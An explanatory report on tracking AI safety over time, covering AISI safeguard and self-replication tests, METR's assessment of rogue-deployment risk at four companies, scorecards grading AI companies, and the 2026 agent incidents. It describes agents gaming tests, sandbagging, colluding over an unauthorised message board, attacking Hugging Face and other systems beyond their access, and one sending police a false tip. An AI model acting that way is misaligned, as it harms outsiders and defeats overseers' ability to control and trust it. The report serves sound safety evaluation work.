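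Breaking a safeguard doesn't necessarily cause harm because, as AISI points out, the answers the model then gives may be wrong or of no use to a novice.

### Capability and robustness

More capable models might resist attacks better because they should be better at recognising harmful requests. To check this, AISI compared models' scores on GPQA, a benchmark of difficult science questions, with how often attacks on them succeeded. The attacks came from a public competition that AISI ran with the security company Gray Swan.

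A model's capability and the robustness of its safeguards were almost unrelated. In a straight-line fit, differences in capability accounted for less than 10% of the variation in robustness (R² = 0.097), so a capability score can't replace a safeguard test. AISI concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

The result describes differences between systems, so it leaves open whether safeguards in general are getting stronger over time.

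A line tracking the best result so far would also be misleading for safeguards. It suits capability because users can choose the best system. But an attacker who can choose among equally capable systems will pick the easiest to break, so the weakest safeguard matters more than the strongest. Safeguards that take seven hours to break on one system offer little protection if those on another with the same abilities take 10 minutes.

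### Why safeguard scores drift

The time to break a safeguard depends on the attacker as well as the system. In the simplest form:

hours needed = strength of the safeguard / skill of the attacker

If attackers become twice as skilled, the hours they need to break a system halve, even though the system has not changed. Skill here includes the attackers' knowledge and tools, both of which improve. In February 2026, for example, AISI announced an automated technique that works against the best-defended systems. An expert who has it may break a 2025 system faster than an expert could in 2025. The hours can also rise without any improvement in the system's defences, for instance if the best attacker leaves the team.

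Ordinary capability tests don't have this problem to the same degree. A mathematics question does not get harder because the examiners have learned something.

In this invented example, the time for the newest system is five hours in both editions:

| System | January's attackers | July's attackers |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 5 hours | 1 hour |
| New system | not yet released | 5 hours |

Safeguards improved between editions, but attackers improved just as fast, so comparing the newest system in each edition makes safeguards appear unchanged. Only retesting the old system shows the improvement. July's attackers need just one hour to break it, and five times as long to break the new one.

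The old system works as an anchor here, but linking the results is harder than for capability tests because human attackers remember what they learned. An expert who broke the old system in January will break it faster in July just from remembering how. The retest therefore needs attackers with July's general skill who have never worked on that system. The system also has to be unchanged, which is not guaranteed because AISI helps companies find and fix weaknesses.

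Using a fixed set of attacks, as in the comparison with GPQA, removes the differences between attackers but introduces another bias. Once attacks are known, developers can train their models to resist them. Scores then improve even if a new attack would work as well as ever, much as a leaked benchmark exaggerates capability. Old attacks therefore tend to make safeguards look as if they are getting stronger, the opposite of the effect fresh attackers tend to have.

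### Signs that a system could escape control

AISI also tests whether models have skills that would help them evade human control, such as copying themselves to other computers. On 11 simplified tasks of this kind, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They did best at early steps, such as obtaining computing power, and struggled with later ones, such as keeping access to it. These scores measure ability, and AISI had no evidence of models trying to copy themselves spontaneously.

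A model could also deliberately do badly on a test, which AISI calls sandbagging. This would undermine the capability figures as well, because a low score would no longer show a lack of ability. Models can sandbag when told to. AISI used an automated monitor to check more than 2,700 records of past tests for unprompted sandbagging. The monitor found no model reasoning openly about underperforming, though in a few cases models noticed they were being tested and acted differently. It read what the models wrote, so it could miss sandbagging that didn't show in the text.

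Such checks depend on people being able to follow what a model is doing. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report from AISI's recent tests that many of the properties monitoring relies on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

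## METR's Frontier Risk Report on control inside four companies

METR, the group behind the time horizon, has also assessed control inside the companies that build the most capable AI systems. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI used for their own work between 16 February and 16 March 2026. METR mainly examined whether these agents could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that keeps running without people's knowledge or permission.

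The report is a snapshot in the strict sense because METR assessed all four companies over the same period and with the same process. METR had access to each company's most capable models at the time, including unreleased ones. The idea comes from METR's *Progress Report* (2025), which set out a plan to assess each company regularly and combine the results into a public assessment of the industry. The four companies are not the whole frontier, since no Chinese developer took part, for example.

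### A fixed date instead of a launch

Outside assessors usually examine a single model when its developer releases it. Suppose a company starts using a model internally to write code in February and releases it in June. A test at release would come four months after that use began, whereas an assessment in March could cover the model soon after it began. If the company never releases the model, no release test takes place.

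Companies also launch models on different dates, so launch tests can't show how four companies compared in the same month. Each company picks its own launch date, so it can choose a time when it will look good. That is harder when the assessor sets the window, though a company can still prepare for a date it knows about.

METR assessed companies rather than models because much of control depends on a company's monitoring, security and staff, which may have to handle every model the company runs.

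A fixed window goes out of date. An agent that a company began using on 17 March falls outside it. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they grow more than fivefold in nine months, so by December the assessment would describe much weaker agents than those in use.

### Means, motive and opportunity

METR sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Means covers what harmful actions the agents could take (capability), motive covers whether they might attempt them (propensity), and opportunity covers whether an attempt could succeed given the company's safeguards and oversight.

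To assess means, METR used six benchmarks, four of them its own, and eight open-ended challenges that ranged from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. The companies also described how they used agents internally. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents could complete software projects that would take experts days or weeks, provided that progress was easy to check. In MirrorCode, a benchmark by METR and Epoch AI, an agent has to recreate a complex program in another programming language without seeing the original code. Agents did this for programs that would take a person weeks to recreate.

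They were much weaker at strategic judgement, stealth and anticipating an adversary. A rogue deployment could not last without those skills, so a high coding score is weak evidence about this risk.

The evidence on motive came mainly from incidents that METR collected from companies' publications, private disclosures and its own tests, where agents had sometimes cheated. METR rated each incident for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond what the user allowed) and deceptiveness (how much the agent did to hide it). An agent that breaks out of its test environment but openly reports doing so would rate high on overreach and low on deceptiveness.

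METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish the tasks, or to look as if they had. It knew of no agent that had taken egregious actions to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. This is somewhat reassuring, but the finding depends on what the companies had noticed and passed on.

METR put little weight on propensity benchmarks or staged demonstrations of bad behaviour. Cotra, writing in a personal capacity rather than for METR, says in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that it is hard to tell from such benchmarks whether a company's training has made a model safer or has only taught it to do well on the test.

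METR assessed opportunity using the companies' accounts of their monitoring, its own experiments and a researcher's tests inside Anthropic. The monitoring caught many cases of harmful behaviour but had gaps.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but lacked the means to make them highly robust. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active company investigation, or kept one running if the company made shutting it down a high priority.

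The reassuring half of this verdict rests on METR's finding that agents were not yet capable enough. METR did not find that they were too well behaved to attempt a rogue deployment, or that monitoring would always stop them. This limit weakens as agents become more capable, and METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

### From private reports to a public one

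The companies took part voluntarily, and METR agreed on a process with them:

1. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. It also supplied non-public information about capabilities, internal use, monitoring and the pace of progress.
2. METR wrote a private report for each company.
3. Each company decided which of its non-public facts METR could disclose, and could redact or anonymise the rest. Until it had approved any such facts, it could leave the pilot without METR telling the public.
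4. METR wrote the public report and sent the companies a draft a week before the planned publication date. This was a notice, not a request for approval, though METR made minor edits and additions in response to comments.
5. METR published the report in May. No company had a veto over the text.

Under some earlier arrangements, METR had to submit its evaluation reports to companies for approval, so the last step made it more independent.

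The redactions are harder to judge because METR mentioned them only where it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a decision it calls subjective. Companies also removed details that supported the main claims, and METR did not mark every removal. METR left out some unflattering claims because they were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. It also tried not to invite comparisons between the companies, so readers cannot tell from the report which of the four had the best control.

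### How silent exit could bias a series

A company has the strongest reason to leave when its private report is bad. Here is an invented series that measures how many hours each company would need to find and stop a rogue deployment:

| Company | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Poplar | 10 | 12 |
| Rowan | 20 | 24 |
| Willow | 30 | 36 |
| Yew | 40 | 60 (leaves before publication) |
| **Average of all four** | **25** | **33** |
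| **Published average** | **25** | **24** |

Every company got slower, but the published average time fell by an hour because Yew left. The slowest published time also fell, from 40 hours to 36.

Readers can avoid part of this error by comparing only the companies in both editions. The average for Poplar, Rowan and Willow rose from 20 hours to 24, which correctly shows that control declined. But this comparison still leaves out Yew, the company with the worst control. If Yew had left before the first edition, readers would not know that a company was missing.

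There is no evidence that a company left METR's pilot. METR's home page lists Amazon among the companies it has worked with to pilot frontier risk assessments, but Amazon is not one of the four in the report. Outsiders can't tell whether Amazon left the pilot, joined a different exercise or came in later, and the same would be true of any company under these rules. Publishing the number of companies that started would remove much of the doubt without naming any that left.

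A company's option to leave can also affect a report when no company uses it, because an assessor who knows that a company can leave has a reason to be selective about what it disputes. METR says that its need for good working relationships influenced which redactions it contested.

### Anthropic's speed-up

METR "tentatively" planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but as of early December no second edition appears to be out. In November, Kinniment and colleagues published new capability results for public models only. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) examines how much AI is speeding up research and development at one company. It continues the spring report's work on the pace of progress but is too narrow to be a second edition.

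METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that the staff held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens for the work.

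METR's main conclusion was that Anthropic is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. The figures behind it vary considerably:

| Basis | Multiple of the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main calculation | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
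| METR's overall judgement | about 2, with 1.3 or 3 no surprise |

The main calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It implies that in the year after October 2025, the company made nearly as much progress as it would have made in two years at the old rate. The calculation is also open to the objection that a point on such an index may not represent the same gain everywhere on the scale.

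METR offers two explanations for the drop from 1.9 to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, so its acceleration may look larger than it was. Or other developers may tune their models to benchmarks more than Anthropic does, which would make their scores less reliable.

Access to unreleased models made a difference here. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic document, to about 1.9. Mowshowitz observes that the public models alone could be explained by a single jump with Claude Mythos and an otherwise unchanged rate, but the internal models don't fit that explanation.

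METR tentatively guesses that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without AI would be about 1.2 times the old one. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. Other causes probably played a larger part in late 2025.

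Short summaries can leave out some of these limits. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) introduces the finding by saying that Anthropic is developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year ago. METR's estimate covers only tasks with clear specifications, and progress on messier work may have been slower.

### What Anthropic removed

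Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the November assessment, but METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether the findings depended on the redacted information. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it aimed to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

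METR's main conclusions included that it saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so readers have to take this conclusion on trust. Even the full evidence might not have settled the matter. METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations remained uncertain about it.

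A company's formal rights are a poor guide to how much it removes. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked under older terms that let Anthropic veto the whole review:

| METR publication | Could a company block it? | What companies removed |
|---|---|---|
| Four-company report, May | No | Nothing important to the conclusions, except where noted |
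| Review of misalignment risks, October | Yes | Nothing |
| Assessment of Anthropic's speed-up, November | Not the main conclusions | Most of the most informative evidence |

The difference is probably due to what each team reviewed. Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed only Anthropic's internal risk report, while the November team saw detailed data that competitors would like to have on how the company trains its models. If that is the reason, the assessments with the deepest access may be the hardest for outsiders to check.

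### Comparing one verdict with the next

The Frontier Risk Report's spring verdict was that agents could "plausibly" start "small" rogue deployments but could not make them "highly robust". The report does not put numbers on these terms, which makes the verdict hard to compare with later ones. If one team of assessors calls a risk plausible at a probability of 10% or above and the next team at 30% or above, a risk that rises from 15% to 25% between their assessments would be rated plausible by the first team and not plausible by the second.

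In August, Anthropic published a report saying that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version of the report, which gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but still found it plausible that the true factor exceeded two. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

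The underlying figures, 1.97 and 1.9, show no rise, though they may not measure quite the same thing. "Not yet by a factor of 2" and "about twice" are both true of 1.97, but someone who read the first phrase in August and the second in November would conclude that Anthropic had passed a threshold in between.

The line matters because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing dangerous capabilities, has a threshold there. The company meets it when overall progress is twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and automation by AI is a plausible cause. In a securities filing in November, Anthropic wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public text that Anthropic had already met it. An interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes values above and below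 two, and METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, while the threshold covers capabilities overall.

A second edition of the Frontier Risk Report would be comparable with the first only if METR kept the same definition of a rogue deployment and attached a probability to "plausibly". METR already has the beginnings of a scale for robustness, because it can ask again whether agents could hide a large deployment from an active investigation and whether they could withstand a high-priority shutdown. A change from no to yes on either question would show that rogue deployments had become more robust.

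The evidence also has to be comparable from year to year. Companies that run twice as many agents will see about twice as many incidents even if each agent behaves as before, so incident counts should be reported with the amount of use. METR would have to give the new agents some of the same challenge tasks. It would also have to report any change in its access, since a company that shares more records in the second year may look worse simply because METR can see more.

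The assessors' judgement may shift too. METR could check this with a version of the bridge study in which the new team grades the spring 2026 evidence as well as its own. If the new team graded the old evidence more harshly than the original team did, stricter grading would explain part of any apparent decline in control.

### The case for voluntary access

METR wrote that the pilot process was "not designed to provide robust accountability", and that future assessments should have clearer standards for what companies disclose to assessors and to the public. But it stands by its conclusions, and it had more direct access and more editorial freedom than in earlier work with companies. It considers the pilot an excellent step towards a process that others can repeat, and wants the whole industry to adopt regular assessments.

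A commenter on METR's post read the same admissions less favourably. The commenter argued that the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, and that METR cannot change this by being careful.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) is some evidence against the stronger suspicion that METR goes easy on companies. It agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the company's models of 15 July was low, but also found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

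The terms have also improved since the spring, at least at Anthropic. In October the company began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. The team has six members and can publish its conclusions without a company veto, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic can still require some redactions, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that this is because some information is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors.

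In her September essay, Cotra argues that even an honest evaluator's verdict is not enough without the evidence behind it. When evaluators publish their evidence, other companies can learn which safety methods work, scientists outside the industry can reach their own conclusions, and the public can tell a good evaluator from an overly friendly one. Cotra accepts that trade secrets make complete openness impossible, but she thinks METR came fairly close in its investigation of the July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The November assessment was less open than that investigation, although METR did disclose which kinds of evidence were missing.

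Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, told TechCrunch that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Repeatable tests would help most with comparing editions of the report, because a later team could run the same tests without reconstructing how an earlier team reached its judgement.

Mowshowitz accepts the redactions as a condition of getting the November assessment, and praises Anthropic for allowing it. But he also backs a proposal by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the US Congress subpoena the company, which could give lawmakers the evidence that Anthropic withheld from the public. A legal duty to take part would matter more for a regular series, because it would also cover companies that never volunteer or that leave when the findings are bad. METR's willingness to contradict Anthropic can't settle the concern about companies opting out, because Anthropic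 kept taking part.

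## Two scorecards that grade AI companies

METR needed inside access to judge control at four companies. Two regular scorecards instead rely on what companies publish and how they behave in public, which outsiders can examine. For the AI Safety Index, a panel of experts gives companies letter grades. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, led from Stanford University, counts how many of 100 kinds of information a company discloses about its main foundation model, a large model that people can adapt to many uses.

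Both scorecards mainly measure what a company does and publishes about its AI, while tests such as AISI's attempts to break safeguards measure the systems themselves.

### How the safety panel reaches a grade

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, publishes the AI Safety Index about twice a year. The fourth edition, Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), came out in July and covers nine companies. FLI chose 37 indicators and sorted them into six domains, such as risk assessment and information sharing. It then gathered evidence up to 3 June from company documents, research papers, benchmark results and news reports. It also sent each company a survey, which five answered.

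Seven outside experts graded the companies on this evidence, each in the domains they knew best. An expert gave each company one grade for a whole domain and decided how much weight each indicator deserved. The total takes three steps:

1. Each letter becomes a number, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F.
2. The average of the experts' grades is the company's score for the domain.
3. The average of the six domain scores is the overall score, which FLI turns back into a letter.

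Averaging the grades hides disagreement among the experts. A company gets a C if every expert gives it a C, but also if half give it an A and half an F. FLI keeps the individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell which happened.

Here are the overall grades from all four editions, with the scores for the last two:

| Company | 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
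| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ (2.67) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C+ (2.31) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C− | C (2.08) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | F | D | D (1.10) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | D | F | D (1.12) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | D− (0.98) | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | D− | D | D (1.17) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | – | F | D (1.02) | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | F (0.33) |
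| **Number of experts** | **7** | **6** | **8** | **7** |

Letter grades can make small changes look large. OpenAI went from C+ to C in 2026 because its score fell by 0.03, apparently crossing a cut-off at 2.3. FLI's text still gives the new grade as C+ in one place.

### Why the average safety score fell in 2026

The average score fell from 1.56 in winter 2025 to 1.27 in summer 2026. About two fifths of that fall came from adding Mistral, which scored lowest. The eight companies in both editions averaged 1.39 in summer.

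FLI kept all 35 indicators from the winter edition and added two, on military use and on how companies respond to serious incidents. Both are in the current harms domain, and they probably don't explain the rest of the drop, because the eight companies did slightly better in that domain than in winter if we convert the letter grades back into numbers. They lost most in risk assessment, where the indicators had not changed and the average fell from about 1.7 to 1.1.

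The companies may have become worse at assessing risk, or the experts may expect more now that models are more capable. The panel also changed, with two of the eight winter experts leaving and one new expert joining. FLI fairly describes the panel as largely unchanged, but a few changes can shift the average of a small panel. If six experts give a company a C and two give it a B, the average is 2.25. If those two leave and a newcomer gives a D, the average drops to 1.86, even though nobody who stayed changed their grade. FLI could show how large this effect is, without naming anyone, by publishing the average grades of the six experts who served both times.

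Experts also differ in how they treat missing evidence. On governance, some found "not much to evaluate" at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers at those companies. The grade of a company that publishes little can therefore depend on who is on the panel.

xAI answered FLI's survey in winter but not in summer, and its grade for information sharing fell from C to D. Meta answered only in summer, and its grade rose from D− to D+. Answering the survey is one of the ten indicators in that domain, so these changes may partly reflect whether the companies cooperated with FLI rather than how safely they acted.

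### A hundred yes-or-no indicators

The transparency index gives scorers less discretion. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) describes its third edition, published in December 2025. The team, mostly academics, wrote 100 indicators, which an advisory board and outside researchers reviewed. Of these, 34 cover the resources used to build a model, such as training data and computing power. Another 30 cover the model itself, and 36 its use after release.

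The team asked 23 companies to report on themselves, and seven did. It compiled reports on six others from public documents, with help from an AI agent. The agent found information the researchers had missed on about 13 indicators per company.

Two team members then independently scored every company on every indicator. They agreed in 89.4% of the 1,300 cases and discussed the other 138 until they reached consensus. Each company could then dispute its scores or add information, which raised the final scores by 9.7 points on average. A company's total is the number of indicators it satisfies, so readers can trace the total back to the individual answers.

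| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | – | 64 | 95 |
| Writer | – | 56 | 72 |
| AI21 Labs | 25 | 75 | 66 |
| Anthropic | 36 | 51 | 46 |
| Google | 40 | 47 | 41 |
| Amazon | 12 | 41 | 39 |
| OpenAI | 48 | 49 | 35 |
| DeepSeek | – | – | 32 |
| Meta | 54 | 60 | 31 |
| Alibaba | – | – | 26 |
| Mistral | – | 55 | 18 |
| Midjourney | – | – | 14 |
| xAI | – | – | 14 |
| **Average of all companies scored** | **37** | **58** | **41** |

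The averages for 2023 and 2024 include companies that are missing from the 2025 edition, such as Stability AI.

### How much of the fall in transparency is real

Wan and colleagues conclude that the progress of 2024 "has deteriorated". They name four possible causes of the lower average: different indicators, different companies, different ways of reporting, and real changes in what companies disclose. They don't estimate how much each contributed. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* reports the fall in the average "with this change in criteria in mind", but its title omits that caveat.

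Only nine indicators stayed the same, while 36 are modified versions of old ones and 55 are new. The team also made some indicators stricter. Under the old rules, a company could earn a point by describing its model's capabilities in terms as vague as "text generation". It now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for.

The published scores make it possible to separate some of the other causes:

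| Companies compared | 2024 | 2025 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All companies scored (14, then 13) | 58 | 40.7 | 17 |
| The nine scored in both years | 55.3 | 49.2 | 6 |
| The seven that wrote their own reports in both years | 56.0 | 54.1 | 2 |

About two thirds of the fall disappears when the comparison includes only companies scored in both years. Most of the rest comes from Anthropic and Mistral, which wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025. Reports that companies write score about twice as high as those the team compiles, partly because companies can include previously unpublished information.

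However, a company that stops reporting on itself does become less open, so this part of the fall is at least partly real. Mistral's main model also changed from one that anyone could download to a closed one.

Even the last row doesn't isolate the effect of the new indicators. If the new indicators are harder to satisfy than the old ones, the seven companies may have disclosed as much as before, or more. To find out, somebody would have to do a bridge study, scoring the 2025 disclosures on the 2024 indicators as well. The average changed little, but IBM gained 31 points and Meta lost 29.

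Comparing answers to the same question gives the clearest evidence of a real decline. OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its computing provider in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data. Stricter criteria can't explain these changes. But Wan and colleagues don't report an average for the nine unchanged indicators, so these examples don't show how much of the overall fall was real.

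### What practices can show about control

A company's practices matter for control because it is unlikely to find a dangerous flaw that it never tests for. Even if it finds one, the result may not change anything if nobody has the authority to stop a release. A missing practice is therefore a warning sign, but having the practice is weaker evidence of good control, because a published policy may not work or the company may not follow it.

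FLI acknowledges that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that has good practices but publishes little about them. The index includes four benchmarks of how models behave, but these are a small part of the total. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the scores don't certify how safely individual models perform.

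Outsiders can sometimes compare a company's whistleblowing policy with its conduct. The experts found Meta's policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, among other attempts to suppress dissent. Similar evidence about how well a company monitors its own AI agents rarely becomes public.

Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B− even though the company weakened its pledge to pause development unilaterally. Early in 2026, it made a pause depend partly on what competitors do. One expert wrote that this retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Despite the weaker pledge, the panel judged Anthropic's framework the most detailed of all, and it evidently gave detail a lot of weight.

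The transparency index measures control less directly. A company earns a point for testing how well its safeguards work and publishing the result, so a filter that stops 30% of attacks would earn the same point as one that stops 99%. A company can also gain points just by publishing what it already does.

IBM's score of 95 means that outsiders can learn a lot about its models, not that the models are better controlled than Anthropic's. Disclosure helps control indirectly, by letting outsiders check a company's claims, but at present they often can't. Three of the 13 companies published evaluations of how well their safeguards work, and none of the three gave enough detail for others to repeat the evaluations.

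The two scorecards nevertheless rank companies fairly similarly, partly because the safety panel also depends on what companies publish. For the seven companies that both graded in December 2025, the rank correlation is 0.71, where 1 would mean identical order. The biggest exception is xAI, which came fourth of the seven on safety and last on transparency.

### What companies did after their first grades

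The best evidence that grading changes conduct comes from the transparency index. The first edition relied on public information. For the second, the team asked companies to submit reports, and Wan and colleagues report that each company disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators. This explains much of the rise from 37 to 58, since *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* used the same 100 indicators as the first edition.

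These changes concern disclosure, and some did not last. AI21 Labs reported the energy it used for training in 2024 but not in 2025. The number of companies that wrote their own reports fell from 14 to 7.

The evidence is thinner for the safety index. The winter edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) noted that Anthropic had promised to publish its whistleblower policy, and by summer it had. The index may have helped, but California's AI law, SB 53, also protects whistleblowers, and we can't know what Anthropic would have done without a grade.

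Other changes went against FLI's recommendations. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also weakened or dropped their pledges to pause. FLI had been grading all three since 2024, but any pressure the grades created was not enough to prevent this.

### Companies' objections

Several companies declined to report to the transparency index in 2025. One said it did not consider itself an AI developer, another said its staff were too busy, and a third said this kind of transparency does not suit companies that sell to businesses. The results weaken the last objection, because the three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses.

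The more serious objection is that disclosure could expose trade secrets and create security risks. Anthropic said it withheld answers on 27 of the 100 indicators to protect proprietary information. Google argued that figures on computing power, combined with other details, could help competitors and malicious actors work out how it builds its models.

Wan and colleagues accept that there are trade-offs, but they think companies can describe their protections against model theft in the detail the index requires while weakening their security little or not at all. Anthropic and Google both did so. The team has also changed some indicators after talking to companies. It now asks for the five largest sources of each kind of data instead of all of them, and it generally awards the point if a company explains that a contract forbids disclosure.

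Google DeepMind has objected that its safety work goes well beyond what the safety index captures. FLI acknowledges that its indicators cover only a subset of important practices. For instance, it can't assess how much companies invest in protecting their models from theft, because companies rarely disclose this. The survey gives them a chance to fill such gaps, though FLI has to trust their answers.

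### An advocacy group as grader

The Future of Life Institute (FLI) also campaigns on the subject it grades. It uses the slogan "Fighting for a human future" on its home page. When it released the winter grades, its president, Max Tegmark, criticised AI companies for lobbying against binding safety standards, as The American Bazaar reported.

In its summary of the 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute calls the evaluation impartial and says it aims to create "reputational pressure". In 2024, Tegmark said the purpose was "not to shame anybody", according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*.

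FLI guards against bias mainly by having outside experts assign the grades. They are volunteers, and FLI says it selected them for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. But FLI chooses the experts, the indicators and the evidence. Some of the experts also lead advocacy groups. Sneha Revanur, for example, is the president of Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation.

Two of the indicators are particularly open to this objection. One is whether a company answered FLI's survey. The other is whether it endorsed an October 2025 statement, which FLI organised, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. A company could control its systems very well and still oppose the ban.

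The effect on the totals is probably small. If the experts weighted all ten indicators in the domain equally, these two together could change an overall score by at most about 0.13 points. That could lift xAI's F to a D−, but it could not change the order of the top three.

The transparency team discloses ties of its own. Percy Liang co-founded the AI company Together AI, and Rishi Bommasani helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Kevin Klyman joined Google in October 2025, after the scores were final, and Bommasani independently reviewed Klyman's contributions.

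Bias is easier to check in the transparency index because anyone can dispute a particular yes or no. FLI's grades depend more on judgement, but FLI publishes the evidence its experts saw. A second panel, chosen by somebody who doesn't share FLI's aims, could grade the companies on the same evidence. If the two panels gave similar grades, FLI's choice of experts would matter less, though its choice of indicators and evidence could still bias both panels the same way.

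## What the agent incidents of 2026 showed about the snapshots

Between July and October 2026, OpenAI, AISI and Anthropic each disclosed that AI agents had acted against outsiders' computers or websites without permission. These incidents provide a way to check the snapshots without relying on a benchmark or a panel of graders. Most happened during tests, so they also exposed weaknesses in the tests and led testers to change their methods.

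### From Hugging Face to the Philadelphia police

The largest incident was the July attack on Hugging Face, the platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI was running cybersecurity tests on several models with reduced safeguards. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, communicated through an unauthorised message board. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

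Many of these agents had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they were trying to get a passing score anyway. They attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how the test was scored. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board were among those 198. The attack could not have helped, because the agents were trying to get past a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not include.

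AISI found an incident in its own cyber testing on 28 July. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to vouch for it. A human maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

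Anthropic disclosed four cases in which Claude models had broken into outsiders' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions said they had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given it to them. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) describes a further report, which Anthropic released in October, on unintended actions on real websites during tests and the company's own use of Claude. Some were government websites, according to The Jakarta Post's *Anthropic discloses fake tip to police among new rogue AI incidents* (2026).

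The best-known case in the October report involved Claude Haiku 4.5, which had to invent and perform example tasks on random web pages. On 18 July it sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved killing (Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). The instructions barred the model from logging in or entering personal data, but Anthropic admitted that they "did not rule out form submissions" (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026).

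### Which statements gave warning

In December 2025, AISI reported no evidence that models would sandbag (deliberately do badly on a test) or copy themselves without prompting. The incidents do not contradict this, because they involved different behaviour. OpenAI's agents were trying to score higher than they deserved, and they broke into other systems to learn about the scoring, not to copy themselves. But the incidents do show that AISI's statement cannot be read as a general assurance that models stay within their limits, since the earliest of Anthropic's four cases dates from January 2026, the following month.

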